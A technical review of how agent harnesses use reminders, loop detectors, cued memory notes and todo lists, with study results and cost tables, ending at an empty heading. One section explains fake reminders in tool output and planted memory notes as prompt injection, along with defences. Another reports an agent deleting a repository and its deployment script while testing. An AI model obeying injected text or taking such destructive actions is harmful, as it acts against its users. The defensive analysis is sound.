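OPENDEV computes a fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and arguments, and keeps the last 20. When the same fingerprint appears three times, the harness skips the call and inserts a warning to try another approach. If the model repeats the call after the warning, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui includes the pause because a model can ignore a warning but can't continue until the user responds.

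The counter in agent_sdk goes up only when identical calls are consecutive. It produces a warning at the third call and never blocks anything. Yu and colleagues count a repeat only when an identical desktop action gets an identical unsuccessful reply. At the third repeat, their harness adds advice to change approach. After six, it blocks the next identical call before it reaches the machine.

These rules would give different results in ordinary programming. A developer fixing a bug runs the tests, edits the code and runs the same tests again. Under OPENDEV's rule, as Bui describes it, the third test run within 20 calls would count as a loop even if the results were improving each time. The other two rules would allow it, because agent_sdk's counter resets when there is an edit between runs, and a rule like Yu's depends on the reply as well as the call. But agent_sdk's counter would not detect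 a model alternating between two failing commands.

All three rules require the arguments to match exactly, so a model that repeats a mistake with a slightly different file name each time will not trigger them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system.

### Notes delivered on a cue

The detectors above look for faults that can occur in any project. A rule such as "don't edit the `migrations` folder" applies to only one project, so someone has to supply it to the harness. Saha built a memory store in which each note has one or more triggers. A trigger can be a file path, a named piece of code, a time condition, an event such as the start of a session, or a close match between the note's meaning and what the agent is doing. It can also combine several conditions. The harness checks the triggers, so the model doesn't have to start a search itself.

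The folder's path could trigger the rule about the `migrations` folder, so that the note would appear when the agent touched a file there. The rule about updating the changelog before finishing is harder to trigger, because Saha's list of events includes the moments before an edit, a command and compaction, but not the moment before the agent finishes. That rule would need a completion check like OPENDEV's.

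Saha tested the system on the task in which an agent had made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two further runs with the same four notes in the store, the harness delivered notes through Claude Code's hooks, which are points in the loop where developers can run their own code. One note, a warning about a particular file, appeared when the agent first touched that file, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. The harness did not repeat the note on later touches, but could deliver it again after a compaction, which might have removed it from the model's input.

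The harness logged 75 trigger evaluations across the two runs and delivered no note at the wrong moment. But this was an easy test of precision, with four notes and one task. A store with hundreds of notes would produce many more matches, and the harness would have to leave some out. Even with four notes, a limit on inserted text kept one out of the list the agent received at the start.

Someone also has to write the notes, because agents rarely save any themselves. Saha supplied the notes in advance. Delivering notes on a cue helps with knowledge that a person or an earlier session has already recorded.

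### Wording

Early versions of OPENDEV answered every failed tool call with a general "try again". Bui replaced this with separate reminders for six types of error. For instance, if an edit fails because the old text no longer matches the file, OPENDEV tells the model that the file has changed and to read it again before retrying. Bui reports that this substantially improved recovery, but again gives no figures.

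The todo reminder in agent_sdk is much softer. Its text includes "just a gentle reminder - ignore if not applicable" and an instruction never to mention it to the user. The hedging makes sense because a timer triggers the reminder whether or not it applies, but it also gives the model an easy reason to do nothing. OPENDEV's reminder about unfinished items can be firmer because the detector has already found a specific item to name.

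A reminder can also be false. The one that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested begins, "You've made edits since you last ran anything." This is usually true right after an edit, but the timed version uses the same sentence every third turn, so it can arrive just after the agent has run its tests. In one of their completion checks, the harness sends a message the first time the agent stops, saying that an automated verification has found the task incomplete. It sends this regardless of the state of the work, so an agent that has finished correctly may then look for something to change.

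### Whose words are they?

OPENDEV sends its reminders as user messages. Bui first tried the system role and concluded that the model treated those messages as background, whereas a user message seemed to call for a response. Bui reports "noticeably higher compliance rates" for the user role but doesn't give the rates. The account is also inconsistent, since it elsewhere describes the error-recovery reminders as system messages. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the roles on two benchmarks, and the user role did better on one and worse on the other.

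When the harness sends a reminder in the user role, the model can mistake it for the user's words, since the role doesn't identify the author. The model may thank the user for a reminder the user never saw or, more seriously, take the reminder as permission. In *Is this machine playing?*, the harness gave the same reply every time the assistant ended its turn: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This works for an agent with no fixed task, but a coding agent that had stopped to ask whether it could delete a database might read the same reply as consent.

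The confusion can continue after compaction. OPENDEV's summary instructions are to preserve all user messages word for word or nearly so. If the harness doesn't filter out its own reminders first, they may appear in the summary as user requests.

One remedy is to label the reminders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues began their system-role reminders with a line stating that the message was automated and did not come from the user. Other harnesses enclose reminders in "system-reminder" tags. OPENDEV's system prompt includes a note that the system adds such tags automatically.

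Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that with newer models, a harness can also append a message with the system role partway through a conversation, and the model will treat it as a system instruction rather than the user's text. The first model to accept such messages was Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, 2026, according to *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*, a report by LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to model providers. Bui's advice dates from March 2026, so it may not hold for models with this feature.

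### Text that imitates a reminder

A reminder tag doesn't prove that the harness wrote the text inside it. agent_sdk adds its reminders to the end of a tool's output, and according to its documentation, Claude is trained to follow instructions inside the tags. But the output may be a web page, bug report or log file written by a stranger. If that text contains something that looks like a reminder, the model receives it in the same message as the real one.

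A fake reminder in tool output is a form of prompt injection, in which text the agent should treat as data contains instructions to it. A model that obeyed anything that looked like a reminder would obey anyone who could get text into its context. Real reminders therefore need a mark of authority that outside text can't copy. A message's role works if only the harness can set it and tool output stays in its own messages. A harness that relies on tags can remove or disable any it finds in tool output before adding its own. Neither measure is a complete defense, because a model may still follow an untagged instruction in a web page.

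Stored notes create the same problem with a delay. An attacker can plant a note with a trigger in the memory store, where it stays until the agent opens the matching file. Saha cites research that found simple rules and filters insufficient against such notes. Saha's own harness labels each note as the record of an earlier AI session that no human has endorsed. It tells the model to treat the note as information to verify, while orders still come from the user and the system prompt. It also adds a warning if the file has changed since the note was saved.

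### What a reminder costs

Where the harness puts a new instruction has a large effect on its price. Suppose that a session has 100,000 tokens of history, all of it cached, and the harness wants to add an instruction of 100 tokens. It can append the instruction at the end, or it can edit the system prompt at the start. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the price of a cached token and *p*<sub>n</sub> the price of a new one, the input for the next call costs

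append = 100,000 *p*<sub>c</sub> + 100 *p*<sub>n</sub>

edit = 100,100 *p*<sub>n</sub>

An edit loses the cache, so the provider charges full price for every token. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the agent Manus, gives prices for Claude Sonnet of $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $0.20 and $8.00 for the company's strongest public model in late 2026. A 2026 Anthropic price list gives $0.50 and $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.8, with the uncached price rising to $6.25 if the provider also stores the tokens in the cache for five minutes. The table uses $6.25 for Opus. The other two rows omit storage charges, which would widen the gap.

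| Model | New / cached, per million tokens | Append at the end | Edit the system prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (2025) | $3.00 / $0.30 | $0.030 | $0.300 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | $6.25 / $0.50 | $0.051 | $0.626 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | $8.00 / $0.20 | $0.021 | $0.801 | 39 |

The difference has grown because the discount on cached text is larger. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price in Ji's figures and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. The harness pays the higher price once per edit, since the provider can cache the new version for the next call. But a harness that edited the system prompt for every reminder would pay it each time.

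Appended reminders are cheap even in large numbers. If a harness added 100 tokens on each of 40 turns and left them all in the history, the reminders would cost about five cents in total on Fable 5.2, including rereading them on later turns. A single edit of the system prompt costs 80 cents. How the model responds to a reminder matters more than the price of adding it. At these prices a reminder costs 0.08 cents, but if it leads to one unnecessary turn, rereading the history costs another two cents, not counting any charge for the model's reply.

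The same reasoning applies to anything that changes during a session. Ji warns against putting the current time at the top of the system prompt. Anthropic's *prompt caching* explains that Claude Code appends its plan mode instructions to the conversation as a message so that the earlier text stays cached.

### Keeping or removing old reminders

OPENDEV leaves its reminders in the history until compaction. Yu and colleagues attach each reminder to a single call and remove it after the model replies. Before every call, their harness adds a count of the actions the agent has used and has left, along with a briefing on the task that a separate pass prepared before the agent began. If these reminders stayed, forty copies would fill the history with repeated text and outdated counts.

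Removing a reminder at the end of the conversation has little effect on the cache, because everything before it is unchanged. Removing an older one loses more of the cache. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* advises against editing or deleting such messages once the harness has sent them, because the cache is lost from that point on.

Harnesses for some Claude models send the model's earlier reasoning back to it so the model can build on it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block of reasoning is tied to the system prompt, the tools and every message before it. If the harness deletes a reminder, the reasoning the model wrote in response to it may no longer be usable.

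### How often to repeat

Bui found that the model learns to ignore a reminder that appears on every turn. Before OPENDEV limited its reminders, some fired on every turn and the agent got stuck responding to them. The limits of two and three came from watching sessions fail and adjusting the numbers, so there is no reason to expect them to suit another harness or model.

Other harnesses space out their reminders but don't limit the total number. In Yu and colleagues' system, sending a reminder resets its counter, so if the model doesn't save when reminded, it gets the same reminder after six more edits. Saha's harness sends each note tied to a file once per context window.

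How many times a harness should repeat a reminder depends on why the model might ignore it and what could happen if it does. An agent that twice declines to finish a todo item may have a good reason, such as the item having become irrelevant, and OPENDEV's rule lets it stop. It makes sense to keep reminding the agent about unsaved work, because the possible loss grows with every edit. If the agent must never break a rule, the harness has to refuse the action, since the model can ignore any number of reminders. The harness already does this with a call that has failed six times.

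## Do reminders change what agents do?

A reminder can change an agent's next action without changing the outcome of the job. For example, a model might run the tests when the harness reminds it to, but misread the output and fail the task. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what a study measures. Some studies measure how closely a model's output matches that of a stronger model, while others count how often the model does what the reminder asks or how many tasks it completes.

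Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether reminders change what agents do. In July 2026, Saha surveyed commercial and academic systems that insert stored notes into a model's input, and found no published figures on how often the notes arrived at the right moment or how much they helped.

### Drift as distance from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift by comparing a test model with GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. At each turn, both models read the same conversation and assign a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence expresses how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

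D<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>y</sub> q<sub>t</sub>(y) ln( q<sub>t</sub>(y) / p<sub>t</sub>(y) )

Here q<sub>t</sub>(y) is the probability that the test model gives to token *y* at turn *t*, and p<sub>t</sub>(y) is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If only two tokens were possible, and one model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.8.

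The researchers tested reminders in two settings. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while new messages pushed it toward a chattier style. Reminders restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. The second setting was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The test model played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and reminders restated that goal at turns 4 and 7. The test models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, open models that were already dated in 2025.

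Without reminders, divergence in the customer simulations stayed within a fairly narrow band rather than continuing to grow, and averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, depending on the model. Reminders lowered it by 6% to 12%. OpenAI's o1 also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the customer's profile and goal, and reminders raised the average ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the flat curves as an equilibrium, a level to which drift returns after a disturbance. To estimate this level, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

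D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + b D<sub>t</sub>

At equilibrium the change is zero. Setting a + b D\* = 0 gives

D\* = −a / b

For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium D\* fell from 20.4 without reminders (*a* = 29.202, *b* = −1.432) to 17.6 with them (*a* = 42.927, *b* = −2.444). Both values are far above the averages of about 6 in the customer simulations but match the scale of the rewriting task, so the drop probably reflects the reminders at turns 3 and 6. For the 70B model, D\* rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

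The lower figure for the 8B model has a further problem. Substituting a = −b D\* into the fitted line gives

D<sub>t+1</sub> − D\* = (1 + b)(D<sub>t</sub> − D\*)

With *b* at −2.444, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1.444. A divergence that starts 1 above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it on the next turn and 2.1 above it on the turn after that. It would never settle at 17.6, because that requires *b* to be between −2 and 0. The slopes for the 70B model, both close to −1, are also weak evidence of a force that pulls drift back, because independent random variation around a fixed average would produce the same slope.

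The researchers also give an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium:

|D<sub>t</sub> − D\*| ≤ λ<sup>t</sup> |D<sub>0</sub> − D\*| + (ε − δ) / (1 − λ)

In this formula, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly an initial deviation fades, ε is the largest random disturbance in a turn, and δ is the average strength of the reminders. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative. After enough turns the first term is close to zero, so the right-hand side becomes negative. The left-hand side is a distance, which can't be negative, so the formula fails when reminders work well. It is useful only to illustrate that noise increases drift and reminders reduce it. The modest fall in divergence and the higher ratings are better evidence, but both come from models that were playing customers, and neither measures whether an agent would complete more tasks.

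### Restating the request or the rules

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured success on tasks when complete requests were split into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs Jay can make in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole request at once.

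The researchers tested whether repetition could make up the loss on four of the tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions and solving arithmetic problems.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
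| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repetition at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The final message also gave the model another attempt at the answer, so not all of its benefit comes from the repetition.

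Even with the final message, both models scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they read the same pieces in a fresh conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their wrong answers. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. A reminder adds correct text to the input but leaves the wrong answers in the history.

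The researchers call the final message unrealistic because software that talks to a person can't predict which turn will be the last. An agent's harness can avoid this problem by restating the request when the model tries to stop. But a coding agent usually receives the whole request at the start, so restating it may help less than it did in this experiment.

Harness builders also repeat standing rules. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models read a file of eight formatting rules and then work through a scripted debugging session. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others forbade something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the number in every reply tested, up to turn 25. Without extra tool definitions in its input, it obeyed the ban on bullet points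 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. One possible reason is that each reply containing the number acts as a reminder for the next, while obeying a ban leaves nothing in the history to copy. Gamage favours attention decay as the main cause, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Gamage recommends restating bans before compliance falls, and writes in the abstract that this restores compliance. But none of the experiment's three conditions repeated the rules. The proposal is reasonable, though the study provides no evidence that it works.

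### Reminders inserted into a coding agent

The most detailed test on a coding agent comes from Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*. They ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in the Claude Code harness and inserted reminders after tool results. Ten of the 32 kinds of reminder followed fixed rules. For example, if an edit failed because the text to be replaced appeared in several places, the reminder was to include more of the surrounding code. For the other 22, a second model read the task, the recent history and the latest tool result, and judged whether the agent was about to make a particular mistake, such as changing shared code without evidence that the bug was there. The harness inserted one of these only if the second model was at least 90% confident, and no more than five times per task.

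With all these reminders switched on, the average pass rate rose from 36.6% to 39.2% across three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Each of the four groups of reminders helped when tested alone. The most useful group applied after an edit, when the agent should run narrow tests and avoid changing more files.

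On 200 other tasks, Luo and colleagues measured how often the model followed its reminders. When they detected an error, they inserted the matching reminder and checked whether the model then corrected or avoided that error. It did so 45.8% of the time. Training on 8,000 successful coding sessions made little difference, raising the rate to 49.3%, but adding 2,000 examples of following reminders raised it to 77.1%.

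A following rate of 45.8% is compatible with a gain of 2.6 points in the pass rate because the following rate covers only cases in which an error occurred, while the pass rate covers every task, including those the model would have solved anyway and those beyond its ability. Suppose a correctable error occurs in 60 tasks out of 100, the model follows the reminder in half of those, and the correction turns a failure into a pass in one case out of ten. Only three more tasks will pass. Luo and colleagues record the two rates separately and warn against substituting one for the other.

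The researchers also tested what they call global reminders. After a failed attempt, a program reads the results of the benchmark's final tests and summarises up to five of the failures. The model then sees this summary throughout a new attempt. In one example, it sees that the patch applied correctly but that two named tests still fail while three neighbouring ones pass. Global and local reminders together raised the average pass rate by 4.9 points for the version of the model with extra training in following reminders. A deployed harness could not produce global reminders, because in ordinary use nobody has a hidden set of tests that defines the correct fix, so the 4.9 points overstate what a harness could achieve. The rise from 36.6% to 39.2% is more realistic because those reminders depended only on events visible during the session.

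### Tests on stronger models

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested seven coding models released in 2026 with their reminder to check recent changes. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, when the reminder came after every edit. Only the system-role version was labeled as automated.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, system role | Terminal-Bench, user role | SWE-bench Verified, system role | SWE-bench Verified, user role |
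|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +7.1 | +14.3 | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +12.0 | +13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | +2.4 | +4.8 | +5.7 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +1.2 | +4.8 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −2.4 | +1.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +4.8 | −3.6 | +14.9 | +5.7 |
| **Average** | **+3.5** | **+5.4** | **+3.6** | **−0.3** |

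A few large gains account for much of each average. Without the two Qwen models, the average gains on Terminal-Bench would be 1.2 points for the system role and 2.2 for the user role. Without MiniMax-M2.5, the average gain on SWE-bench Verified in the system role would be 1.7 points.

Those large gains may be partly due to chance. The researchers used a subset of each benchmark and ran every task three times. Most of the results differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, which implies fewer than 90 runs per model on each benchmark. A gain of 3.6 points therefore means about three more runs passed. MiniMax-M2.5 also improved on SWE-bench Verified under all 17 designs in the study, and both Qwen models improved on Terminal-Bench under all 17. Either these models benefit from almost any prompt to check their work, or they scored low by chance in the runs without one.

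On average, agents with reminders wrote 7% to 25% fewer tokens than agents without them, perhaps because they caught some errors before building on them.

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to write reminders suited to the agent's current situation. Before each of the agent's actions, this second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the task and the last eight messages and updates a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts. It then either writes a reminder, which the harness includes only in the agent's next call, or writes nothing. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed a regular member. The agent without reminders paid compensation based on the claim, while the agent with reminders received a message to rely on the verified records.

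On 85 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate from 37.6% to 45.9% (seven more tasks) and Opus 4.6's from 43.5% to 45.9% (two more). On 278 customer service conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Sonnet 4.5 improved from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus 4.6 from 66.2% to 68.7%.

A stronger model was also checking Sonnet 4.5's work at every step, so the gain can't be attributed to the reminders alone. When Opus 4.6 wrote reminders for another copy of itself, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The method also needs extra calls to an expensive model before each action, whereas a fixed reminder costs almost nothing.

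### When reminders do harm

A reminder can be wrong, unnecessary or too frequent. Wu and colleagues found reminders that presented a guess as fact, repeated something the agent already knew, or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks. When they replaced Opus 4.6 with an untrained Qwen3.5-27B to write reminders for a larger Qwen model, the number of tasks solved in one test fell from 56 to 54. With the same model after training, the number rose to 58. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that reminders from a model that writes them poorly may be worse than none.

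*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* gives a clearer example of nagging doing harm. Its experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to supervise other small models searching for answers to questions. With a single agent, an untrained supervisor that stepped in about once per task raised the average score by 1.84 points, and training the supervisor increased the gain to 6.66 points.

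The researchers then had the model supervise a team of five agents with different roles. At each handoff between agents, the supervisor could add a note or send the work back. An untrained supervisor that intervened at every handoff lowered the average score from 42.5 to 35.3 and increased the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. When its interventions numbered about a quarter of the turns, the score fell by only about one point. A trained supervisor that intervened at every handoff raised the score by 5.3 points, with 11.9 turns per task. Intervening often did the most harm when the interventions were poor. Sending work back is more disruptive than a reminder, so reminders alone would probably have added fewer turns.

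Frequent reminders did little harm in a similar comparison with a stronger supervisor, Opus 4.6. Wu and colleagues removed the supervisor's option to stay silent, so Sonnet 4.5 received a reminder before every action on τ²-bench. It succeeded in 61.5% of conversations, against 61.2% with selective reminders. Selective reminders did better on the airline tasks, 78% against 72%, but the difference is three conversations out of 50. Reminding Sonnet before every action may have done little harm because Opus 4.6 wrote a new message each time, whereas OPENDEV's model, which came to ignore constant reminders, kept seeing the same template.

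Repeatedly refusing to let an agent finish is more expensive. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that rejecting the agent's work, whether or not anything was wrong with it, raised average pass rates by 2.1 to 6.2 points but cost at least about 1.5 times as much as a normal run. They got better value from a separate model that examined the finished work, ran its own checks and reported specific faults. It raised pass rates by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at no more than 1.25 times the normal cost.

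### Following without finishing

An agent can also fail because it follows an instruction to check its work. In one Terminal-Bench task from the same study, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a code repository that deployed a website automatically. When an instruction at the start told it to test the result, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test and, with it, the script that triggered the deployment. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task. It passed without the instruction.

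An agent that follows a reminder is far more likely to complete its task when little work remains. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that often calculated the right answer but surrounded it with suggestions for further work, so the grading software could not extract it. When asked for the event rate of a distribution, the agent replied with just "4.4" only after the harness had asked twice. Of 98 tasks in which the harness asked again and repeated the original question, 94 recovered, mostly because the agent only needed to state its answer more clearly.

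On some tasks, the right response to a reminder is to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified tasks with obstacles that blocked their progress. One harness inserted reminders that gathered the evidence of the obstacle, including the commands the agent had tried, and prompted the agent to consider whether it could fix the problem or should ask a person for help. A comparison harness monitored the agent in the same way but inserted nothing. For the five main kinds of obstacle, no run in either group passed the official tests before the researchers restored the environment, so the pass rate at that stage can't show whether the reminders helped the agent recognise that it was stuck.

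### Training the behaviour into the model

A model that acts correctly with a reminder can be trained to act the same way without one. Luo and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B in three stages. They first trained the model on the 8,000 successful coding sessions and then on the 2,000 examples of following reminders. For the final stage, they made two copies of the resulting model, a student and a teacher, and repeated the following steps on a pool of 4,000 tasks.

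1. The student attempts a task without any reminders, and the benchmark's tests decide whether it succeeded.
2. If it succeeded, training makes the actions it took more likely in future.
3. If it failed, a program goes back through the session and writes reminders for the points where the student went wrong. It also writes a global reminder from the final test results.
4. The teacher reads the student's failed session with the reminders added. It does not attempt the task itself. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be, given the reminders.
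5. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student still sees only the original session, so it has to learn to respond to the underlying event, such as a failed test.

The quantity that training reduces in step 5 is the same kind of divergence that Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift:

L = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( student(· | h<sub>i</sub>) ‖ teacher(· | h<sub>i</sub>, R<sub>i</sub>) )

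Here *N* is the number of tokens the student wrote, h<sub>i</sub> is everything before token *i*, and R<sub>i</sub> is the set of reminders that apply at that point. A local reminder applies only to the turn after the event that prompted it, and the global reminder applies throughout the session. The researchers compared only the 100 most important candidate tokens at each position to save computation.

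Suppose an edit has just failed, and the student gives a probability of 0.8 to repeating the same command and 0.1 to reading the file again. After a reminder that the text no longer matches, the teacher might give 0.2 to repeating the command and 0.7 to reading the file. Training moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities, so it becomes more likely to read the file after seeing the error message alone. The researchers replaced the teacher with a copy of the current student four times during training. Keeping the original teacher throughout or updating it continuously gave worse results.

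On the 200 diagnostic tasks, recorded errors fell from 446 for the original model to 378 after the first training stage and 222 after the last. The average pass rate on the three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 47.9%, with no reminders in use. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 44.4% to 55.9% after the same training.

The final stage added 6.3 of the smaller model's 11.3 points. The coding sessions and the examples of following reminders had already raised its average to 41.6%. The final stage combined reminders with practice on successful attempts, and Luo and colleagues report no run that used the successful attempts alone, so it is unclear how much of the 6.3 points came from the reminders. Their comparisons do show that the examples of following reminders prepared the model for the final stage. Without those examples, the final average was 44.3% instead of 47.9%, probably because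 the model learns little from a teacher that ignores reminders.

Using final test results is less of a problem here than it was for reminders inserted during a task, because developers can run hidden tests on training tasks and the finished model doesn't need them. The trained model's 47.9% is also higher than the roughly 46.5% that the second-stage model reached with both local and global reminders in its input.

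This kind of training suits general habits, such as reading an error message before trying again. It can't teach a model a rule specific to one project, or a request the user has just made. The harness still has to put those in the model's input, and may have to repeat them.

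## Do todo lists and written plans help?

With a todo list, the model writes part of that repeated text itself. When it calls the todo tool, the harness stores the list and confirms this. The call doesn't change project files or run a program, and its only lasting effect is to add text about the steps and their progress to the model's input. The list can therefore help only if that text changes what the model does next.

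### A list from start to finish

Suppose the model writes a three-item list at turn 2 of the login-bug session and updates it at turns 10, 25 and 46.

| Item | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Turn 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of the login bug | in progress | completed | completed | completed |
| Fix the login bug on the website | pending | in progress | completed | completed |
| Fix the login bug in the mobile app | pending | pending | in progress | completed |

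Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, describes a todo-list tool in which each item needs an identifier, a description, a status and a priority, and only one item can be in progress at a time. The instructions Fan and colleagues wrote for their harness also say when to write and update the list. For any job of about three steps or more, the model must first write a plan. It should mark each item completed as soon as the work is done, rather than several at once, and add new items as it discovers them. A harness can enforce the format, for instance by rejecting a list with two items in progress.

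### Keeping the list in view

Both of these tools make the model retype the whole list with every change, so it can drop an item by mistake. Szeider's agent has no separate tool for reading the list, because its harness never shortens the history and the latest version is always in the input. Earlier versions also stay in the history, with out-of-date statuses.

A harness can instead offer a tool that changes one item, given its identifier and new status. The model then writes less and can't lose an item by leaving it out. But unless the tool's reply includes the full updated list, the model has to work out the current list from the original and all the later changes.

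In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model also rewrites the whole list, but the harness appends a temporary copy to each input, so the model doesn't have to find the latest version earlier in its context. Above the copy is an instruction to keep the list up to date.

The table compares the three designs in the login-bug session. It assumes that the list takes 150 tokens, a change to one item takes 25, and the input grows by 1,750 tokens per turn.

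| Design | Tokens the model has written by turn 40 | How far back the current list is at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Model resends the whole list | 450 | About 26,000 tokens |
| Model changes single items | 250 | Original about 66,500 tokens back, latest change about 26,000 |
| Model resends the whole list, harness appends a copy to every input | 450 | At the end |

Like reminders, the appended copies are cheap, at about five cents over 40 turns on Claude Fable 5.2. Updates can cost more if the model uses a separate turn for each one. At turn 40, a separate turn costs about 1.6 cents even with a full cache, so three late in the session cost about as much as all the appended copies.

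### Manus's todo.md

The agent Manus used to keep its todo list in a file called `todo.md` and tick off items as it worked. Ji explained in July 2025 that each time the model rewrote the file, it repeated its goals at the end of the input, where they would get more of its attention. A typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls, long enough for the model to drift off topic or forget its earlier goals. Ji called the technique recitation and presented it as a way around the "lost in the middle" problem.

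Ji's article gives no measurements, and its explanation fits current models less well than those of 2023, because distance alone is now less of a problem. Recitation might still prompt a model to act on an unfinished item by putting that item next to the latest tool result, but that is a different argument from Ji's.

Manus dropped the file within months. Ji described the change in an October 2025 webinar with Lance Martin of LangChain. A viewer published the transcript as *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. Ji said that in logs from March or April of that year, "maybe one third of the action is about updating the to-do list". Manus now has a separate planner agent, which the main agent calls as a tool. The planner can run on a different model, and Ji values it partly because it can review the work from outside.

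The one-third figure is an estimate from memory, and the logs it describes are older than the article that recommended recitation. Ji also said in the webinar that `todo.md` "still works" and can produce good results, but that it was replaced because it wasted turns and tokens. His account shows that updating a list can use many turns and tokens, but it is little evidence either way on whether a list keeps an agent on its task.

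### Removing the plan from a fixed harness

Fan and colleagues ran the most informative test of a list that the model writes for itself. Their harness could switch planning on or off without changing anything else, including how it shortens the history. Switching planning off removed the planning instructions in the system prompt, a first-turn reminder to make a plan, the copy of the plan at the end of each input, and the planning tool itself. The test can't separate the effects of these four parts. It also doesn't measure the effect of planning itself, because a model without the tool can still plan in its reasoning.

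The researchers tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30B, 120B and 550B parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. The arrows in the table run from planning off to planning on.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, pass rate | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
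| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified. For the two strongest models, it barely changed the pass rate but cut the cost on that benchmark by about 30%.

Of the eight differences in pass rate, only the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench Verified is statistically significant. Fan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based only on tasks that passed in one condition and failed in the other. If planning made no difference, about half of those tasks should pass only with planning and the other half only without it. The 550B model solved 10 fewer problems out of 500 with planning. If, for example, 60 problems had changed result, 35 for the worse and 25 for the better, chance would produce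 a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. On Terminal-Bench, the largest difference was four tasks out of 89.

All three larger models scored the same or lower with planning on both benchmarks, but the results neither establish nor rule out that planning makes strong models slightly worse. The researchers ran each setting once per task and tested only the pass rates for significance, not the costs.

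### Why weak and strong models responded differently

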